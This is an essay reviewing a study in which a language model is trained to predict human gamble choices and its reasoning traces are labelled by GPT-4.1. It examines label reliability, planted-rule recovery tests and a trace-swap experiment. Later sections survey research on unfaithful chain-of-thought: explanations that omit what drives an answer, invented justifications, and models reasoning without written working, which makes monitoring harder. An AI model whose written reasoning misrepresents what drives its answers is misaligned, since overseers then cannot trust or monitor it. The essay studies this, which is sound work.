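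Speech from their task was easier to code than Zhu and colleagues' traces in one important way. A player either mentioned adding 8 and 3 or didn't, and a program can check whether the result is 11, but there is no such check on whether a sentence expresses risk aversion or the certainty effect. However, speech is messier than a language model's itemised text, and traces that use textbook terms may be easy to label.

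Agreement can be much lower when the categories are psychological. *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026) compared three language models with human coders on discussions in software communities. Agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models also overused or underused particular categories, even when the researchers changed the prompt. Such biases can distort a ranking of mechanisms because, unlike random errors, they don't partly cancel out over thousands of labels. Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't help, since it makes the model repeat the same mistakes.

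Labelling errors can also lead to wrong scientific conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 language models. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. About 31% of the conclusions were wrong even with the best models, and about half were wrong with smaller models. The most common error was missing a real difference.

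The risk varied from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for classifying ideology or the way a text frames an issue. Naming the mechanism in a thought seems closer to the harder tasks. But errors were most common when a result was near the threshold of statistical significance, and less common for larger effects. So the finding that "expected value" is far more common than "loss aversion" would probably hold with a different summariser. The order of risk seeking (710) and probability weighting (470) is less certain, as are small changes in a label's share during training.

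Baumann and colleagues also found that the choice of prompt explained less than 1% of the variation in risk. This is mild evidence that the three examples in GPT-4.1's prompt did little harm, although rephrasing an instruction is a smaller change than naming some of the possible answers. Despite this small average effect, a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect by picking from a few models and rephrased prompts.

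Human labels protected better against false positives than any amount of unchecked model output. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the false-positive rate was around 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers combined human and model labels without a correction. For a similar check here, two psychologists could label a few hundred thoughts in a few days. Wurgaft and colleagues' coders needed about 10 minutes per transcript to build a graph, and labelling a short paragraph should take much less. The psychologists' agreement would show how well people can tell these mechanisms apart.

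Others who label language models' reasoning already do something like this. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) used two language models to label programming traces with a fixed set of eight actions, and two people independently relabelled a random sample.

### Taking the categories from the traces

Several teams have examined the traces first and then named the categories they found, instead of starting from a fixed list of terms.

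The simplest approach is to let a language model label steps in its own words and then clean up the labels. *TRACES* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to label 6,897 steps of mathematical reasoning this way. It produced 162 different labels for one model's steps and 179 for another's, and the researchers merged common labels by hand. Merging would also remove most of the near-synonyms in Zhu and colleagues' list.

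Categories that fit one set of traces may miss something in another. *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation* (2025) tests for this. Two experienced programmers developed categories from 725 traces and then applied them to 425 others. They set aside whatever didn't fit, which led them to add a category for checking code style. GPT-4.1 had no way to set aside a thought that didn't fit any established term.

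*The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) automates more of the process. A language model proposed 4,057 pairs of opposing strategies, and a clustering algorithm reduced them to six dimensions, such as how the reasoner verifies its work. Four people reviewed 25 responses each and found the categories reasonable in most cases. This test is fairly lenient, because people may accept a sensible-sounding category they would not have chosen themselves.

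Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, test their categories by using them to predict which model wrote a trace. They show a language model two traces for the same question, written by different models, and ask it to describe how the reasoning differs. The language model then marks these features in other traces, and a simple statistical classifier uses the marks to make the prediction. When the classifier gets a trace wrong, the language model looks for further differences and adds them to the list. The team gives well-known models code names such as "Omelet" to stop the language model from relying on prior information about them.

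The classifier identified which of two models had written a new trace with 80% to 100% accuracy when the models differed substantially in size, origin or speciality. When they differed in size, it was on average 11.7% more accurate than a classifier using categories that researchers had fixed in advance. The method also found behaviour that nobody had thought to include, such as text-only models trying to "visualise" molecules by writing out their structure. Five runs with different random seeds produced similar features. But the team used only one language model to find the features, and they warn that the list may be incomplete because the search stops once the features distinguish the two models.

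This method would suit Zhu and colleagues' question about what training changed, because it could compare traces from before and after reinforcement learning without restricting the answer to textbook terms. It might also find something trivial, such as a new style of heading, since any consistent difference helps to identify which model wrote a trace.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) groups the sentences in a model's reasoning by the model's internal activity as it processes each one, rather than by their text. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs this activity from a few components, finds between 5 and 50 recurring patterns. A language model then reads sentences from each group and names the group. A badly chosen name can still mislead readers, but it can't change which sentences are grouped together.

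To test the categories, the team had a language model judge whether sentences could be sorted reliably using the names and descriptions, whether they fitted their categories well, and whether the categories were distinct. When the team retrained one autoencoder with five random seeds, an average of 93.3% of its patterns matched between runs. The team also asked a person to name 15 categories from the example sentences alone. Eight names matched the language model's, six matched partly and one didn't.

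In the mismatches, the person tended to describe the subject matter, as in "Calculate physical properties", while the language model described a mental operation, as in "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues preferred the language model's version for their purposes. But if GPT-4.1 also tends to describe mental operations, it may label ordinary remarks about money and odds as psychological mechanisms. The team also found agreement scores of only 0.45 to 0.52 overall between people and their language-model judges, though agreement was much higher for well-defined categories.

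Their main result suggests that mechanism labels would be more useful if they recorded when a model uses each mechanism. They tried to make untrained models reason like trained ones by triggering the right kind of reasoning at the right moment. On mathematics problems, this closed about 76% of the gap in accuracy between the untrained models and those trained with reinforcement learning. In two models they examined more closely, triggering a random kind of reasoning instead closed only 20% to 28%. Timing was therefore very important, and totals over thousands of problems don't record it. A theory of risky choice should similarly specify which gambles make people cautious. Zhu and colleagues' labels could help if the team reported them for each problem. Readers could then see, for example, whether "risk aversion" appears more often when one option is certain.

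### How much of the reasoning survives

Even accurate labels may leave out the part of a trace that matters, and a summary's readability doesn't show whether this has happened. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had GPT-4o-mini condense traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to fewer than 100 words. People who read the summaries found them much easier to follow than other people found the full traces. They were also more likely to agree that there were no major gaps or missing steps, with a typical rating of 4.54 out of 5 against 3.33, even though the summaries had material removed.

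The team also trained four smaller models on the full traces or on the summaries. Three of the four answered questions more accurately after training on the traces than on the summaries. The traces therefore had something useful that the summaries lacked, though it may have been extra length or repetition rather than a missing idea.

Chen and colleagues found a similar loss when they had models summarise their own reasoning, expand the summary back into a full trace and answer from that trace. One model, with 1.7 billion parameters, became significantly less accurate even when nobody had edited the summary.

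Summaries of ordinary documents also lose or distort material. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), human summaries were more accurate to the source than those of five language models in 68% of comparisons. The figure fell only to 65% when the models first listed the most important claims and the evidence for them. *ReadingMachine* (2026) warns that systems which summarise documents and then summarise the summaries often drop minority claims and smooth over disagreements. Zhu and colleagues partly avoid this by having GPT-4.1 label each thought separately. But their main chart shows only the eight most common labels, so it would omit a mechanism that explains a small class of gambles very well.

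*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) offers indirect evidence, since it studied answers instead of summaries. It gave models misleading hints and found that in 55.4% of the cases where the reasoning acknowledged a hint's influence, the answer didn't mention it. A summariser that reads the reasoning has a better chance of catching such influences, but only if its instructions allow it to report them. GPT-4.1 had to return psychological terms, so it couldn't have reported, for instance, that a model chose 70% because it was a convenient round number.

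Researchers could measure how much information is lost by using labels if they fit a simple statistical model that estimates the percentage in each trace from its labels alone. The estimate would probably be poor for "expected value" and "risk aversion", because those two labels could accompany a prediction of 30% as easily as one of 70%. Adding the direction and strength of each mechanism should improve the estimate, and the size of the improvement would show how much the labels had left out.

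## Tests on choices generated by a known rule

In a recovery test, researchers replace the human choices in choices13k with artificial ones that follow a rule they wrote. They then train a model on these choices and summarise its traces, knowing what the summary should contain. This tests the training, the traces and the labels together. With the human choices, researchers can't tell whether a list of mechanisms is right, because nobody knows exactly why the participants chose as they did.

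Cognitive modellers routinely test their methods on choices generated by a known rule. Wilson and Collins advise researchers to simulate data from every model they are considering, fit all the models to each simulated dataset, and count how often the model that generated the data fits best (*Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, 2019). Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues consider such tests essential for judging automated systems that propose theories (*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation*, 2026).

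Zhu and colleagues ran three tests on choices generated by a known rule. In each test, they kept the Qwen backbone, the prompt and the reinforcement-learning settings the same and changed only the choice proportions.

### Choices that follow expected value

In the first test, everyone chooses the option with the higher expected value. The share choosing option B is therefore 100% if B's expected value is higher, 0% if it is lower, and 50% if the two are equal. In the $27 problem, B has an expected value of $31.70, so the correct answer is 100%, compared with 71% in the human data.

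The model quickly learned to write traces that calculate and compare expected values, and "expected value" became the dominant label. "Rational choice theory", which is rare in the human data, came third. Only the data had changed, so the traces evidently respond to it.

"Risk aversion" came second, even though the rule includes no risk aversion. The artificial people who follow it would give up a certain $49 for an even chance of $100 or nothing. Zhu and colleagues describe the references to risk aversion as occasional, so the label was probably much rarer than in the human data, where it made up 30% of the listed counts.

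Other common labels included "all-or-nothing thinking", "black-and-white thinking", "herd behavior" and "bandwagon effect". Zhu and colleagues count all-or-nothing thinking as a correct answer, but the term normally refers to a person who judges things in extremes. The artificial people only compared two averages and would have switched options over a difference of one cent, so only the choice proportions were extreme. They also agreed with each other because they all followed the same rule, without influencing one another. These labels seem to be human motives attached to a pattern in the numbers. That could happen with real choices too. The list from the human data includes 14 counts of "bandwagon effect", even though the problems contain no information about what other people chose.

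Expected value is also an easy rule to recover. The backbone calculated expected values before any training, and expected value was the most common label in the human data too, so a method that always ranked it first would have passed. The second most common label is also the same in both lists. The differences further down are better evidence that the labels depend on the data. For example, loss aversion is third in the human list but 13th in the list for the generated choices.

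### Choices that depend only on the number of outcomes

The second rule is a harder test because a model is less likely to start with the right explanation. Under this rule, people prefer the option with fewer possible outcomes, regardless of the payoffs and probabilities. Two thirds of people choose an option with one outcome over an option with two.

In the $27 problem, option A has one outcome and option B has two, so 67% of people choose A and 33% choose B. Raising the $92 prize to $92,000 would change nothing. (The formula printed in the paper gives one third for both options, which must be a mistake because the shares have to add up to 100%. The figures here follow the paper's description in words.)

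During training the reward rose toward 0.97, which corresponds to an average error of about three percentage points. A model that always answered 50% would have scored 0.83 on the $27 problem, so the trained model had evidently learned to use the number of outcomes.

Its traces also referred to simplicity and complexity more often. One trace contains the correct observation that option B has more possible outcomes and that people often avoid such options, followed by the claim that these options can lead to "decision fatigue and heuristic shortcuts". Nothing in the rule corresponds to fatigue, so the model had identified the right feature of the gambles but attached an invented psychological process to it.

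The label "complexity aversion" rose only from about 16th most common to about 6th. Around five other labels were still more common, even though a single mechanism had produced all the choices and the model predicted them almost perfectly. Some of the five may have been near-synonyms, and merging those would raise the label's rank. But Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the traces did not focus exclusively on complexity. A sixth-place label may also be rare, since the sixth most common label in the human data accounts for just 2.7% of the listed counts.

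The false explanations could persist as long as they didn't change the prediction, because the model then lost no reward. Yu and colleagues even found that their model became more accurate on matrix-manipulation tasks as its reasoning shrank to vague or incomplete plans.

### Random choices

In the third test, the share for option B was a random number between 0% and 100%, with every value equally likely, so nothing about the gambles could help predict it. The best strategy is to answer 50% every time, which misses by 25 percentage points on average and earns an average reward of 0.75. Always answering 70% would earn an average of 0.71.

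The model ended up predicting 50% throughout, and its traces degenerated into gibberish in several languages. Gibberish is a much better failure than a confidently stated theory of random numbers, because any reader would notice it.

Sullivan and Koller (2026) help explain the gibberish. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, they prove that when the reward depends only on the final answer, a model's reasoning can move arbitrarily far from ordinary language without reducing its reward, whereas supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning puts a fixed limit on this drift. The proof shows only that such drift is possible, and their experiments concern new but coherent ways of writing rather than complete breakdown. With random targets, training reinforces every word of whichever completion happens to land closest, which probably pushed the wording in arbitrary directions. Zhu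 and colleagues included a small penalty for moving away from the backbone, but it was evidently too weak to stop this.

Readers can't assume that a model will write gibberish when its explanations are unreliable. The model that fell to 50% on human choices still wrote readable traces. Human choices contain real patterns as well as noise, so a model trained on them can write readable traces even if some of its explanations fit only the noise.

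### What this means for the human data

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the traces adapt to the structure of the data. They suggest that the leftover explanations come from the prompt, which presents the task as one about human choices. This is plausible, but they used the same prompt for the human data. If the prompt leads the model to mention risk aversion when explaining choices generated without it, it probably does the same with real people's choices, and an unknown share of the 5,210 counts for "risk aversion" would come from the prompt. The backbone's existing tendencies and the examples in GPT-4.1's labelling instructions could have the same effect.

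A low count is just as hard to interpret. "Complexity aversion" ranks 31st of 33 labels in the human data, with 11 counts. It ranked only about sixth even when complexity aversion determined every choice, so a mechanism that affects a tenth of human choices could easily end up near the bottom of the list. The 11 counts therefore don't show whether complexity matters to people.

Wilson and Collins show why a test should check how often a method reports a rule that isn't there, as well as how often it finds one that is. They simulated five models of how people choose between two slot machines. Their procedure always identified random responding correctly, but it often classified data from the other models as random too. If all five models are equally likely to begin with, a verdict of "random responding" is right only 54% of the time. The most complex model combines learning from rewards with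 a habit of repeating choices. The procedure identified it in only 30% of the cases where it had generated the data, but was right 97% of the time when it chose that model.

"Expected value" may be like random responding in this example, since it could be common whatever rule people follow. "Complexity aversion" may be more like the complex model, easily missed but informative when it appears often. Three tests are too few to calculate these probabilities for the labels, but they can provide a baseline. If "risk aversion" made up 10% of the labels when everyone followed expected value, the increase from 10% to 30% would be better evidence about people than the 30% on its own.

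### A harder recovery test

A stronger test would use rules that are hard to tell apart, including some that psychologists have no name for. Each rule below predicts that 71% of people will choose option B in the $27 problem, the same share as in the experiment.

| Planted rule | What a correct summary would name |
|---|---|
| 42% of people choose the higher expected value and 58% guess | Expected value and guessing |
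| 57% choose the higher expected value and 43% follow the complexity rule | Expected value and complexity aversion |
| Everyone values payoffs by their square roots and chooses somewhat inconsistently | Risk aversion |
| 71% choose the option whose largest prize is an even number | A preference for even top prizes |

The second rule is especially useful because it leads many people to take the sure $27 even though none of them is averse to risk. A summary that explained these choices by risk aversion would sound sensible but be wrong. The rules produce different choices on other problems, so a model trained on thousands of problems has a chance to tell the rules apart.

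The artificial data should also be as noisy as the real data. Zhu and colleagues used exact proportions for their expected-value and complexity rules, whereas the human proportions come from about 16 people per problem. Wilson and Collins found that models that are easy to tell apart in data with little noise can be hard to tell apart in noisier data, and recommend matching simulations to the real data as closely as possible.

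In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) measured how noise affects AutoCog, a system in which language models propose theories as computer programs. They simulated people who chose between products on the basis of expert ratings, following a well-known strategy that the team had left out of AutoCog's starting theories. A language model then scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the mechanism in each recovered theory matched the true one. The average score was 0.70 without noise, 0.60 when coin flips replaced half the choices, and 0.53 when they replaced three quarters. Given purely random choices, AutoCog produced theories equivalent to guessing.

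For mixtures, researchers could borrow from the benchmark in *Searching for What Matters* (2026), which has 351 planted mechanisms. Some apply only to part of a population, and others reverse when another variable changes. The benchmark translates hypotheses from ordinary language into a structured form that specifies such conditions. Summaries of risky choices could be scored the same way, with full credit only for specifying which people or gambles a mechanism applies to.

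Some tests use rules that psychologists haven't already described, to see whether a method can find something new. Prystawski and colleagues tried this with judgments of which sequences of coin flips look more random. In one of their "alien" rules, a sequence seems more random the more heads it contains. Their system, which also writes its theories as programs, recovered these rules better than it recovered published theories. AutoCog had more trouble. It found the exact mechanism behind some odd strategies, such as always alternating between options, in at least two of three runs. For two others it needed up to 20 rounds of experiments instead of five, which its team attributes to a bias toward established theories.

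To run such a test, Zhu and colleagues would first have to let GPT-4.1 use plain descriptions as well as established terms. If they then generated choices with the even-number rule and the model's predictions stayed poor, they would know it had missed the rule. It would be more worrying if the predictions became accurate while the traces still discussed risk aversion, because the same result with human data would look like success.

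Researchers can separate these failures by measuring what a model learned as well as what it reports. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained two OpenAI models to imitate 100 invented people, each with random preferences about things such as a flat's size and ceiling height. They first estimated the models' preferences from new choices, and these estimates correlated with the planted preferences at 0.84 and 0.87. They then asked the models how much weight they gave each feature. These reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the preferences estimated from the models' choices, compared with 0.10 and −0.01 for reports from the same models before training. The models had therefore learned the preferences much better than they could describe them, though their descriptions were far better than guesswork. The models gave these reports separately from their choices,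 but the same comparison would work for reasoning written before a choice.

Zhu and colleagues could test their explanation for the leftover labels with a neutral prompt, asking the model to predict two percentages from a description of the options without mentioning people or psychology. If risk aversion disappeared from the expected-value test, the original prompt was probably the cause. If it remained common when the team used the neutral prompt with human choices, there would be much stronger evidence that it reflects something in those choices. The model might predict human choices less well without knowing they were human, but the control would be worth the loss of accuracy.

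The results would fit in a table with a row for each planted rule and a column for each mechanism the summariser reports. Each row would show how often the method finds a rule that is there, and each column would show how far to trust a reported mechanism. Even a perfect table would show only how the method performs in the best case because, as Wilson and Collins warn, the process behind real behaviour is probably more complex than any rule a researcher would plant. But the test is feasible. If each run took 320 chip-hours, as the original did, testing four rules with two prompts would take 2,560, about as much as Zhu and colleagues used for their pilot runs and controls.

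## Whether the model's prediction depends on what it writes

In the recovery tests, the model predicted artificial choices well, but its traces included mechanisms that had played no part in generating those choices. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model's predictions depend on its traces by giving each of two models the other's traces.

### The swap experiment

The untrained backbone and the model trained with reinforcement learning each wrote a trace for every test problem. The team deleted the JSON prediction at the end of each trace, gave the remaining text to the other model, and had that model write a prediction from it.

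| Trace used | Backbone's error | Trained model's error |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | .0694 | .0148 |
| The other model's | .0212 | .0695 |

With the trained model's traces, the backbone typically missed by 15 percentage points instead of 26. The traces removed about 88% of the difference between the two models' own errors (.0482 of .0546). The backbone had not been trained on human choices, and only the text in its input had changed, so the improvement must have come from the text.

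The remaining 12% is the difference between how well the trained model and the backbone predict from the same traces. The trained model does somewhat better, so training also seems to have improved how the model turns reasoning into a number.

In the reverse swap, the trained model predicted no better than the backbone when given the backbone's traces, despite its training on 13,102 problems. If its predictions had not depended on the text, its error would have stayed near .0148.

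The degrees of freedom in the significance tests imply that each comparison is missing about 325 predictions, and the paper doesn't explain why. Both comparisons involve the backbone's traces, so perhaps about a fifth of those traces led to no usable answer. The missing predictions can't account for the result. Even if the backbone had been exactly right on every missing problem, its error with its own traces would have been about .054, still far above .0212.

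Zhu and colleagues also checked whether any model that predicts well will write useful traces. They gave the two supervised copies the step-by-step reasoning prompt, deleted the JSON predictions and passed the traces to the backbone. The backbone's error was .0785 with traces from the copy trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning and .0728 with traces from the Centaur-style copy. Zhu and colleagues call both figures comparable to the backbone's usual .0694, but judging by the standard errors, the traces from the ordinary copy seem to have made its predictions slightly worse.

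The supervised copies had learned to predict people's choices, but their traces didn't reflect what they had learned. This is unsurprising, since they weren't trained to write traces. The paper doesn't report how accurately these copies predicted after writing a trace. If a copy wrote an unhelpful trace and still predicted as accurately as it did without one, it would be a clear example of a model whose prediction doesn't depend on what it writes.

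### What the text passes on

The swap shows that the trained model's traces contain most of the information behind its better predictions. That information need not be an explanation.

The trace could help the other model simply by containing the answer. Making a final prediction is one of the five kinds of reasoning the team found in the traces, so a trace might include "about 70% of people will choose B" just before the JSON. Deleting the JSON would leave that sentence in place, and the other model would only have to copy the number. A prediction without a number, such as "a clear majority will prefer B", would help nearly as much.

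The errors give mixed evidence about copying. With the backbone's traces, the trained model's error was almost identical to the backbone's own, as expected if it copied numbers from the text. But if the backbone had copied numbers from the trained model's traces just as reliably, its error would have been close to .0148 instead of .0212. Either some of those traces don't settle on a number or the backbone sometimes predicts a different one. Comparing the predictions problem by problem could reveal more, because two models can have the same average error without giving the same answers.

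The traces might also have helped by making the backbone's predictions less extreme. According to Hong and colleagues' figure, always predicting 50% gives an error of about .0488, well below the backbone's .0694, so the backbone's predictions must often be too extreme. A trace containing only a remark that people would be divided could move them towards 50%. If that reduced the error to .0488, it would account for about 43% of the improvement without any information about which gamble people prefer. This is only a rough estimate, because Hong and colleagues' figure comes from a different selection of problems. Researchers could check it by moving the backbone's original predictions towards 50% by a fixed fraction and measuring how much of the improvement that reproduces.

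Human readers saw much less difference between the two sets of traces. The 20 people who compared them, with the final predictions removed, chose the trained model's trace as more reasonable in 61.5% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. So whatever makes these traces so much better for prediction only modestly affects how reasonable they seem. It could be a well-judged percentage, a hint about how divided people will be, or more accurate arithmetic that readers didn't check.

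A stricter swap would delete every percentage and every statement about how many people will choose each option, leaving the calculations and the psychological remarks. If the backbone's error still fell to around .02, the reasoning would be responsible for the improvement. An error that rose back towards .07 would mean the improvement had come mainly from the predictions stated in the traces.

### Which mechanism does the work

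Even a stricter swap would replace the whole trace at once, so it couldn't show whether the prediction depends on the expected values, the remark about risk aversion or something GPT-4.1 never labelled.

As the supervised copies trained, "expected value" became more common in the traces from ordinary fine-tuning and less common in those from the Centaur-style copy, but neither set of traces helped the backbone. Mentioning expected value more often is therefore not enough to make a trace useful, which is one reason to be cautious about the labels.

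Researchers could test a particular mechanism by editing one part of a trace and leaving the rest alone. Suppose the trace for the $27 problem gives option B an expected value of $31.70, then adds that many people will prefer the guaranteed money. In one version, they could change $31.70 to $26.70, which makes B look slightly worse than A. In another, they could keep $31.70 and delete the remark about guaranteed money. If changing the figure lowered the prediction for B by 30 points and deleting the remark raised it by only one point, the "risk aversion" label would refer to a sentence that had almost no influence on the prediction.

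Averaging the shift over many problems would rank mechanisms by how much they affect predictions. With about five thoughts per trace, deleting each one in turn would take roughly 7,300 short predictions for the test problems, a tiny fraction of the computing needed for training.

The model still has the original gamble in its input and may detect that the edited figure, $26.70, is wrong. If it then predicts as though the figure were $31.70, it can probably estimate the expected value without writing it down. Deleting a sentence can also disrupt a model's prediction for reasons unrelated to the idea removed, so researchers should compare the effect with that of deleting a neutral sentence of similar length.

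### When training makes reasoning matter less

Research on other tasks gives some idea of what such tests might find. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues steered language models towards wrong answers by arranging example questions so that the right option was always A, and the models justified their answers without mentioning the pattern. The same year, Lanham and colleagues cut short or altered models' reasoning to see whether the answers changed. Later studies have refined this approach.

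The closest comparison is the study by Yu and colleagues, who also used GRPO. Their tasks were puzzles and calculations with checkable answers. Their main results are for a Qwen2.5 model with three billion parameters, while Zhu and colleagues' backbone has seven billion. Yu and colleagues measured two properties of the reasoning before and after training.

Causal importance measures how much the model's answer depends on its trace. The researchers cut the trace after each token and make the model answer immediately. At each cut, they compare the probability of the model's final answer with its probability after the full trace, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The score is the average divergence over all the cuts.

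For example, suppose the final answer has a probability of 10% throughout the first half of a trace and 80% throughout the second half. The divergence between those two probabilities is about 0.40 on a scale with a maximum of 1, so the score for the whole trace is about 0.20. If the probability is 80% throughout, the score is zero, because the model would have given the same answer without the reasoning.

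Sufficiency measures whether someone else could get the answer from the trace. The team deletes the answer wherever it appears word for word and gives the rest to another language model, GPT-4o-mini, which answers once with the question and once without it. The trace counts as sufficient if the two answers match. The test is lenient because a trace can pass with steps missing, but a trace that fails is probably too vague to follow.

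Training reduced sufficiency in 17 of the 40 tasks and causal importance in 19. In 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. The team also trained a Llama model with three billion parameters on the same tasks. In an extreme case, its entire trace for a logic puzzle called futoshiki at the end of training was "reasoning process here", a phrase it had copied from the prompt.

On tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned were on average about five percentage points less accurate than the copies that Yu and colleagues trained to answer directly. On tasks where at least one score ended high, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate.

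The swap experiment suggests that the choice model's reasoning matters more than we would expect from this pattern. We would expect it to matter little, because supervised fine-tuning predicts human choices just as well without any reasoning. The size of the backbone model may be one reason for the difference. When Yu and colleagues used a model with seven billion parameters, sufficiency generally improved during training, though causal importance still ended near zero on some tasks.

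How much a model has to learn may also matter. In the three-billion-parameter model, both measures rose reliably on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. They also rose on a set of hard mathematics problems, where accuracy went from 11% to 56% and causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51. Training cut the choice model's squared error by almost 80%, which is also a large improvement, but there is no obvious way to convert that into percentage points of accuracy.

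### Answers that come before the reasoning

A model may also settle on its answer early and spend the rest of the trace justifying it. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by stopping models after each sentence of reasoning and making them answer. Qwen3-4B, a later model from the same company as the model Zhu and colleagues built on, changed its answer in only 32% of queries. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens on average.

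That 32% is an average over very different tasks. The table gives the share of queries in which Qwen3-4B changed its answer at least once. The last column leaves out changes that the model soon reversed.

| Task | All changes | Lasting changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with numerical answers | 80.6% | 76.5% |
| Writing a search query | 46.5% | 37.0% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 41.4% | 33.0% |
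| Choosing a software tool | 2.3% | 1.2% |

Predicting a choice proportion resembles the mathematics task more than it resembles the other tasks, because the model has to produce a number and often calculates expected values on the way. The overall figure of 32% is therefore a poor guide to how the choice model behaves. The comparison with mathematics is inexact too, because a mathematical answer is usually right or wrong, whereas a change in the predicted proportion from 68% to 71% is too small to count as a real change in the prediction.

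Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined the models' internal activity instead of interrupting them. They used the logit lens, which converts that activity, partway through a model's processing, into probabilities for the next word. This let them estimate when a model had committed to the correct answer and compare that with when the answer appeared in the trace.

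Across nine models and seven sets of problems, the two agreed at only 61.9% of steps. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the backbone that Zhu and colleagues used, agreement was 72.4% overall, but 57.9% on mathematics and 30.7% on a planning task. The most common mismatch, making up 58% of those detected across all models, was a step that the model wrote after its internal commitment had stopped changing.

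Most of these later steps seem to have had little effect. When Li and colleagues replaced the text of steps that showed only this kind of mismatch, accuracy hardly changed, but it fell more when they replaced other steps. They also found that writing a chain of thought tended to improve accuracy most where the timing matched worst, although this correlation came largely from one planning task. A trace can therefore help a model reach the right answer without accurately showing when the model reached it.

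Someone reading only the text may not be able to tell which steps these are. Three language models that judged the traces without access to the internal activity usually classified the mismatches differently from the logit-lens method. GPT-4.1 also lacked this access when it labelled Zhu and colleagues' traces, so it would give a mechanism the same label whether the mechanism appeared before the model settled on 70% or in a later paragraph justifying that number.

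### Reconciling the two kinds of evidence

The swap experiment and the early-answer studies can both be right, because they test different things. Stopping a model early shows what it would answer without the rest of its reasoning, while a swap gives it reasoning that may point to a different answer. A model might be able to answer without any written reasoning and still follow whatever reasoning it is given.

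Before writing anything, the trained model might already recognise the $27 problem as one where about 70% of people choose B. It would then write a trace that leads to 70%, and the backbone would read that trace and also predict about 70%. If the trained model instead received a trace that points to 90%, it would continue in line with the text and predict 90%. This would produce the observed swap results even if the reasoning passed on the original prediction but played no part in forming it.

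Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by applying the early-answer method to the choice model. They would cut each trace after every thought, have the model give its two percentages immediately, and measure the error at each point.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The error is near .0148 before any reasoning | The model settles its prediction first, and the trace passes it on |
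| The error falls gradually over the trace | The reasoning helps to produce the prediction |
| The error stays high until the trace states a percentage | The model works out the number at that point, and the earlier reasoning may or may not contribute |

If the error stayed high until the model wrote the percentage, the editing experiments would show whether the earlier reasoning had contributed. If the error fell sharply after the expected values and barely changed after the remarks about psychology, the summary should present expected value as the main influence and leave out most of the biases.

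Yu and colleagues' measure of causal importance would need adapting for this purpose because it tracks the probability of one exact answer. A model whose prediction stayed between 65% and 75% throughout might give "71" a low probability until the last sentence. The score would then be high even though the reasoning had barely changed the prediction. Measuring the distance in percentage points between each early prediction and the final one would avoid this.

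A high error before any reasoning would also be somewhat ambiguous. Training rewarded the choice model for predictions that came after its reasoning, so its immediate answers might be poor only because it was never trained to give them. Researchers could check this by training a simple statistical model (a probe) to predict the eventual percentage from the choice model's internal activity before it starts writing. Datta and colleagues used a similar probe to detect when an answer had settled, which let them cut about 500 tokens per query from Qwen3-4B's reasoning with a loss of less than 2% in accuracy.

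The trace could still be right if the model reaches its prediction early, because the model might compare expected values internally and then describe that comparison correctly. Researchers would have to examine the model's internal activity to confirm this.

### Models that can do more without writing

More recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties people rely on to oversee AI systems are weakening. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that in the institute's tests, without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a student with strong competition results about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. A separate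 analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, gives a rough range of eight minutes to one hour for the same model.

The trend seems to come partly from general improvements in language models. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) finds that models reason better without a chain of thought when their original training has made them better at predicting text. Some changes to their architecture also improve this kind of reasoning.

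This complicates the choice of a backbone for studying human decisions. The poor results with the smaller Gemma backbone seem to favour using the strongest model available, which would probably write more accurate and more varied explanations. But its predictions might depend less on what it writes. The $27 problem takes only two multiplications, an addition and a comparison, and a model that can do 40 minutes of competition mathematics without writing out its reasoning doesn't need to write those steps down. The swap result for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model can't be assumed to hold for a larger one, so each new backbone would need its own test.

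### Training a model to use its reasoning

If the tests showed that the choice model made little use of its traces, researchers could try to make it use them more. Yu and colleagues tested two ways to do this.

One approach was to teach the model to write good reasoning before starting reinforcement learning. A stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, wrote step-by-step solutions for eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. The smaller model was trained to reproduce only the reasoning in these solutions, not the final answers. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency at about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Accuracy rose from around 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

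Somebody would first have to write the examples for human choices. If a psychologist explained 64 gambles in terms of prospect theory, the model would probably explain the other 13,000 in the same terms. Its predictions might then depend on the traces, but the theory would have come largely from the psychologist.

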